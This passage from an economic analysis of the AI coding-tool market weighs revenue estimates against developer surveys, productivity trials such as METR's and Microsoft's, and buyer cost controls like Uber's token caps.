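In the middle case, the ceiling falls from $241 billion to about $202 billion if the tools replace staff instead of adding output. Across all cases, the generous estimate is more than eleven times the cautious one. The assumed share accounts for a factor of five in that difference, so choosing a large share produces a large market estimate.

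September's rate of $34.0 billion is 2.7% of the middle estimate of what developers cost and 14% of the middle ceiling. The market has plenty of room to grow, but these percentages don't show that it will.

Sellers could reach the ceiling only by taking the entire gain, which would leave buyers no reason to buy. The share sellers can keep depends on competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and several cheaper rivals sell similar tools, and Anthropic's newest model in September cut the cost of a task by about 40%. If sellers kept a fifth of the gain in the middle case, the market would be worth $48 billion a year, about 40% more than in September.

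The calculation also assumes that employers can turn saved time into money, which Kite failed to persuade buyers of. SaaStr reports Menlo's finding that 55% of the increase in companies' AI spending came from new budgets, 22% from software budgets and about 23% from labour and all other budgets combined, so most of the money so far hasn't come from wages. These shares cover every kind of AI, and coding may differ.

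The ceiling can also be too low because it is based only on the people who write software today. That leaves out Lovable's customers, who were never going to hire a developer, and any software that companies would commission only if it became much cheaper. The calculation also holds the number of developers and their pay fixed while assuming that tools do up to half of their work. Employers might respond by hiring fewer developers or by starting many more projects, and either would change the total cost on which the calculation is based.

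## What revenue shows about adoption and value to buyers

Market estimates add up what buyers pay for coding assistants. They don't show how many people use the tools, how much work the tools do, or whether the tools are worth more to buyers than they cost. Surveys, usage records and controlled trials give more direct evidence of these things, though each has weaknesses.

### Users, use and price

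The revenue of a seller that charges for use is the product of three numbers:

revenue = users × use per user × price per unit of use

If 1,000 developers each run 100 agent tasks a month at $0.50 a task, revenue is $50,000 a month. That revenue would double if the number of developers, the number of tasks each one runs, or the price per task doubled.

| | Users | Tasks per user | Price per task | Monthly revenue |
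|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 | $0.50 | $50,000 |
| More users | 2,000 | 100 | $0.50 | $100,000 |
| More use, at a lower price | 1,000 | 250 | $0.40 | $100,000 |
| Higher price | 1,000 | 100 | $1.00 | $100,000 |

A seller whose revenue doubled may have twice as many users, or it may have the same users paying twice as much for the same work. The latter is roughly what happened to heavy Copilot users when GitHub began metering them in June 2026. Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% has the same ambiguity.

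### How many developers use agents

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), the best recent count of users, covers more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide. Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used a coding agent at work at least weekly, and 68% used one daily.

| Used at work | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | – | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
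| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| JetBrains' own AI tools | – | 9% |
| OpenCode (free, open source) | – | 7% |

Copilot's share had been 29% a year earlier. In the United States, 47% of developers used Claude Code.

JetBrains sells competing tools, so it has an interest in its survey's results. It set quotas by region and reweighted the answers so that people familiar with its products would not dominate. But people who volunteer for a long survey about programming tools may still be more interested in new ones than their colleagues are.

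In January, 90% of developers regularly used some AI tool for coding at work, according to JetBrains (2026). If nine in ten now use agents every week, sellers can add only about 11% more professional developers. Revenue growth beyond that has to come from heavier use, higher prices, or people outside the profession, such as Lovable's customers.

Comparing the survey with revenue suggests that spending per user has already risen a lot. Claude Code's share of developers grew 2.2-fold between the two surveys. Its revenue run-rate grew 3- to 11-fold, from $1.25–2.5 billion early in the year to an estimated $8–14 billion in May and June. This implies that revenue per user grew 1.5- to 5-fold.

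Cursor's reported revenue run-rate doubled from $2 billion in February to about $4 billion in May, while its share of developers fell by a third. If both figures are right, Cursor earned about three times as much per developer as it had a few months before. Part of the decline in share came from China, where it dropped from 28% to 16%. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because JetBrains' January figures come from a different survey series, but someone looking only at revenue would not have known that Cursor's share was falling.

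Use per person is also evidence of adoption. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it. OpenAI's usage study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), found that the company's median researcher produced more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

Weekly use can also mean very little use. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (JetBrains, 2026) reports who or what the same developers said had written their code in the previous month. On average, they said that agents wrote 47% of it and that they wrote 38% with some AI assistance and 27% by hand. The shares add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Only 22% of developers let agents write more than four-fifths of their code. About 23% still wrote roughly three-quarters of their code by hand and let agents write about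 a tenth, and most of them presumably count as weekly users.

### Why executives name a different leader

A survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz instead found GitHub Copilot ahead in coding. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports on 100 senior executives at some of the world's largest companies, all with at least $500 million in revenue. The Decoder gives Copilot's share as 74% of companies. Andreessen Horowitz discloses that it has invested in OpenAI and that it did not choose the respondents at random.

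One survey counts companies and the other counts developers. A company counts as a Copilot customer even if only a few of its programmers use it. If 74% of companies had bought Copilot and 28% of their developers used it, then 21% of all developers would use it, which is JetBrains' figure. The two samples cover different companies, so this only shows that both figures can be true.

Sierra Ventures' *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026?* found that Copilot led among executives with 74%, compared with 53% for Claude Code. Among engineering teams, Claude Code led with 93%, compared with 70% for Cursor. Sierra attributes Copilot's lead among executives largely to existing contracts with Microsoft. Wang and colleagues similarly found that 65% of companies prefer products from established suppliers when these are available, because of trust, fit with existing systems and easier purchasing.

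Timing also explains some of the gap. Andreessen Horowitz published its survey in January, when JetBrains put Claude Code use at only 18%, so Copilot may still have led among developers.

Unused licences are very profitable for the seller, but a buyer's finance department will cut them first once it can see which programmers use theirs.

McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in May and June for its annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). About 20% said their organisation was scaling coding agents, meaning that it had gone beyond experiments and pilots. The share was 31% at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

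JetBrains found that 90% of developers use agents every week, while McKinsey found that only a fifth of organisations are scaling them. Both can be true because McKinsey's respondents work in every industry, including many companies with few programmers, and a developer can use an agent daily while the employer still calls it a pilot. Sellers probably have many more company-wide contracts to win, but those contracts will probably often cover people who already use the tools, some of them on personal subscriptions that the contracts will replace.

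### A few users do most of the work

Use is uneven even among people with the same tool. Cursor reports that the top 10% of its users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens, about 18 times as many per person as the other 90%. The heaviest users run several agents at once. In the most engaged group, 86.6% had started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

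Output is just as uneven. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, using Cursor's data, that the median user generates about 700 lines of code a week with the tool, while a user at the 90th percentile generates close to 9,000. According to Tech Times' *Cursor's 18-Month Data Shows Vibe Coding's Real State* (2026), the top 1% produce 46 times as many lines as the median user but only 15 times as many merged commits, which are sets of changes added to a shared project. The heaviest users' lead is therefore about two-thirds smaller when measured in merged commits instead of lines, and even a merged commit may be worth little.

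Concentration on this scale means that revenue can double without any change in what most users do. If the top tenth of users account for two-thirds of the tokens and everyone pays by the token, revenue doubles when that tenth uses two and a half times as many tokens and everyone else's use stays the same. The growth then comes entirely from heavier use by a small group, which may or may not spread to other users.

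### Trials of code completion

A company can buy more of a tool every year without gaining from it, especially while it is still learning what the tool can do. Controlled trials are the best way to test whether it gains, because they compare similar developers, or similar tasks, with and without AI. The earliest trials tested code completion.

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those who had Copilot finished 55.8% faster. The task was close to ideal for a completion tool, because the program is short and self-contained and thousands of people have written one before. Most programmers, however, spend much of their time reading and changing existing code.

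*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which Cui and colleagues tested Copilot in the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. According to MIT Sloan, Microsoft gave a random group access for seven months and Accenture did so for four, while the third company gave everyone access over two months, with some teams starting up to six weeks before others. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more.

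The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Results also differed by company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives the rise in weekly pull requests as 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

Both trials show that code completion made programmers somewhat faster, at a time when Copilot offered little else. They don't measure what an employer gets today from a subscription that costs more and mostly pays for agents.

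### Trials of agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers. They listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

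*Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity* reports that participants in the trial mostly used Cursor with Claude models. Cursor already offered completion, chat and an early agent, so the trial tested a mixture of tools. The models were much weaker than those released since November 2025.

METR (2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025, when Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers would no longer work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

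A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Seven take two hours each with or without AI, and the other three take ten hours each without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 44 hours to 20, a saving of 55%. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial finds no saving.

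METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. That supports METR's explanation, but 12% is still modest, and the withheld tasks would have to be quite different for the average speedup to be large.

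The developers' refusal is itself evidence of demand. METR offered $50 an hour for work on projects of their own choosing, but a growing share of developers declined because they would have had to do half the work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which discouraged people too. People can value a tool because it makes work less tedious, even when it saves their employer little time.

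A much larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services company in India to no AI, Copilot with Anthropic's smallest model, or Copilot with both that model and stronger Claude models. In one day, participants had two sessions of three and a half hours to add features to a program whose code had never been online, and hidden tests graded their work. The experiment took place in August, and its registration lists no results yet. The trial should show how much a better model is worth to a buyer, though one day of set exercises will reveal little about maintaining a program for years.

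| Trial | Tool tested | Participants | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Completion | 95 developers, one task | 55.8% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Completion | 4,867 developers, three companies | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, early 2025 | Completion, chat and an early agent | 16 developers, 246 tasks | 19% more time |
| METR, from August 2025 | Mainly newer tools, including agents | 57 developers, over 800 tasks | 4–18% less time, unreliable |
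| Bennett and colleagues | Copilot with weaker or stronger models | 6,806 employees | Not yet reported |

There is no good randomised trial of recent agents, so the best evidence comes from observing people after they adopt one. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, in early January 2026. They estimated that these engineers merged 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%, based on a comparison with colleagues who never adopted either tool. The gain had not clearly faded after four months.

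Microsoft's engineers already had completion, chat and the editor's agent, so the 24% gain is what command-line agents added. But the tools were not assigned at random, and engineers who take up a new agent in its first week probably benefit most from it. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI, and they found a larger gain in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI (25%) than in weeks when they used Claude Code (11%). Their survey of engineers did not explain the difference.

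Other evidence suggests smaller gains. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that pull requests rose only 10–15% between November 2024 and February 2026, while nearly every team adopted AI tools.

### From more code to more software

More pull requests help a buyer only if they lead to better or cheaper software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. It compares code completion and agents using the same method, which none of the trials does.

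| Tools adopted | Increase in commits | Increase in releases |
|---|---|---|
| Completion only | about 40% | 10% |
| Completion and all kinds of agents | 180% | 30% |

A release is a finished version that people can install. Agents more than quadrupled the gain in commits but only tripled the gain in releases, which remained small.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and the study estimates it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is low. For illustration, give code and review equal weight and let both start at 1:

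output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code increases tenfold, output rises by 26%, which is the limit for extra code alone. Raising output further would require more review or less need for it.

The study covers mostly public code, so it leaves out the internal software that many large buyers write. It also can't measure quality well. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites other work in which projects that adopted agents had roughly 18% more warnings from automated checks and 39% more complex code, which makes later changes harder. Buyers have to deal with these problems after the seller has booked the revenue.

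Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study uses five of them, which is a reason to distrust any single number. They conclude that AI coding assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support simple claims that hold everywhere.

Users estimate far larger productivity gains from AI than studies have measured. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR asked about both because people often use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and such jobs tend to be worth less. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong earlier participants had been, gave the lowest estimates. Tan (2026), in *Where Enterprises are Actually Adopting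 AI*, relays claims from companies in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio that their best engineers have become 10 to 20 times as productive, which is far more than any trial has found.

Even modest estimates of the productivity gain can justify a purchase, because programmers are expensive. A $200 subscription pays for itself with a very small gain. But for a developer who costs $12,500 a month and uses $1,500 of tokens, the break-even gain is 12%. At $3,000 of tokens it is 24%, which equals the entire gain in pull requests at Microsoft, so the employer would break even only if the extra pull requests were as valuable as the ordinary ones.

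The effect on profits is hard to see so far. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 80% of respondents say AI has made them more productive, but only 37% say it has added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. These answers cover every kind of AI, not just coding assistants. A more concrete sign of value is that 32% said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. This saves money, but the organisation has to maintain what it built.

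### What buyers did when the bills came

Uber is the best-documented case. It encouraged staff to use AI by ranking teams by use on an internal leaderboard, and it spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Orosa says in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over* that use spread to 95% of roughly 5,000 engineers and that heavy users cost up to $2,000 a month each. Willison (2026) is not surprised by the overrun, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular agents would become.

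Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers: "That link is not there yet" (Fortune, 2026). A leaderboard that rewards use encourages people to use the tool even for work that isn't worth doing, so part of Uber's bill probably bought very little.

Uber kept buying AI coding tools but limited each employee to $1,500 a month in tokens for each agentic coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). That is a high limit, about what the top 5% of Claude Code users on company plans were spending in the third quarter. If all 5,000 engineers reached it on one tool, the bill would be $90 million a year, or 2.6% of the $3.4 billion that Uber spent on research and development in 2025.

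A cap like this doesn't affect the typical user, but it can noticeably cut the seller's revenue. Someone who spent $2,000 a month on one tool can now spend at most $1,500, a quarter less. If a customer's use were as concentrated as Cursor's, and a cap cut spending by the top tenth of users by a quarter, the customer's total bill would fall by about a sixth.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that soon after the end of April, Microsoft announced internally that it would end Claude Code licences for most of its engineers within about a month and move them to Copilot CLI. They don't give a reason, but Microsoft owns Copilot and so had motives that other buyers lack. SmarterX describes it as racing to replace expensive outside models with its own. Still, a large customer could plan to move most of its engineers off Claude Code within weeks, and few business software products are that easy to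 replace.

Other buyers can keep the tool and change the model. Cursor tests models on its own benchmark and publishes the average cost of a task at list prices. In November 2026 the figures included:

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 63.7% | $6.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 56.5% | $10.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50.0% | $2.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 43.8% | $1.41 |
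| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 37.5% | $0.31 |

A company that moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 pays 73% less per task for a score 6.5 points lower on this benchmark. Moving to Gemini 4 Neon instead saves 38% and raises the score. A company could easily use a cheap model for routine jobs and an expensive one for hard problems, and its developers might hardly notice.

Most companies have not yet restricted use. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about a tenth said the same of coding agents. The organisations that gained most from AI reported limits on coding agents about three times as often as the others, presumably because they use agents the most. Sixty percent of respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI in the coming year.

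The number of users looks like the most secure part of sellers' revenue, since many developers now refuse to work without AI, even for pay. Use per person and price are much less secure, because managers can cap use and competitors can push prices down. Suppose that over the next year a seller gains 5% more users and each user runs 50% more tasks, while the price of a task falls by 40%, as it did for Anthropic's customers when they moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Revenue would fall to 94.5% of its previous level (1.05 × 1.5 × 0.6), even though more people used the product and each used it more.
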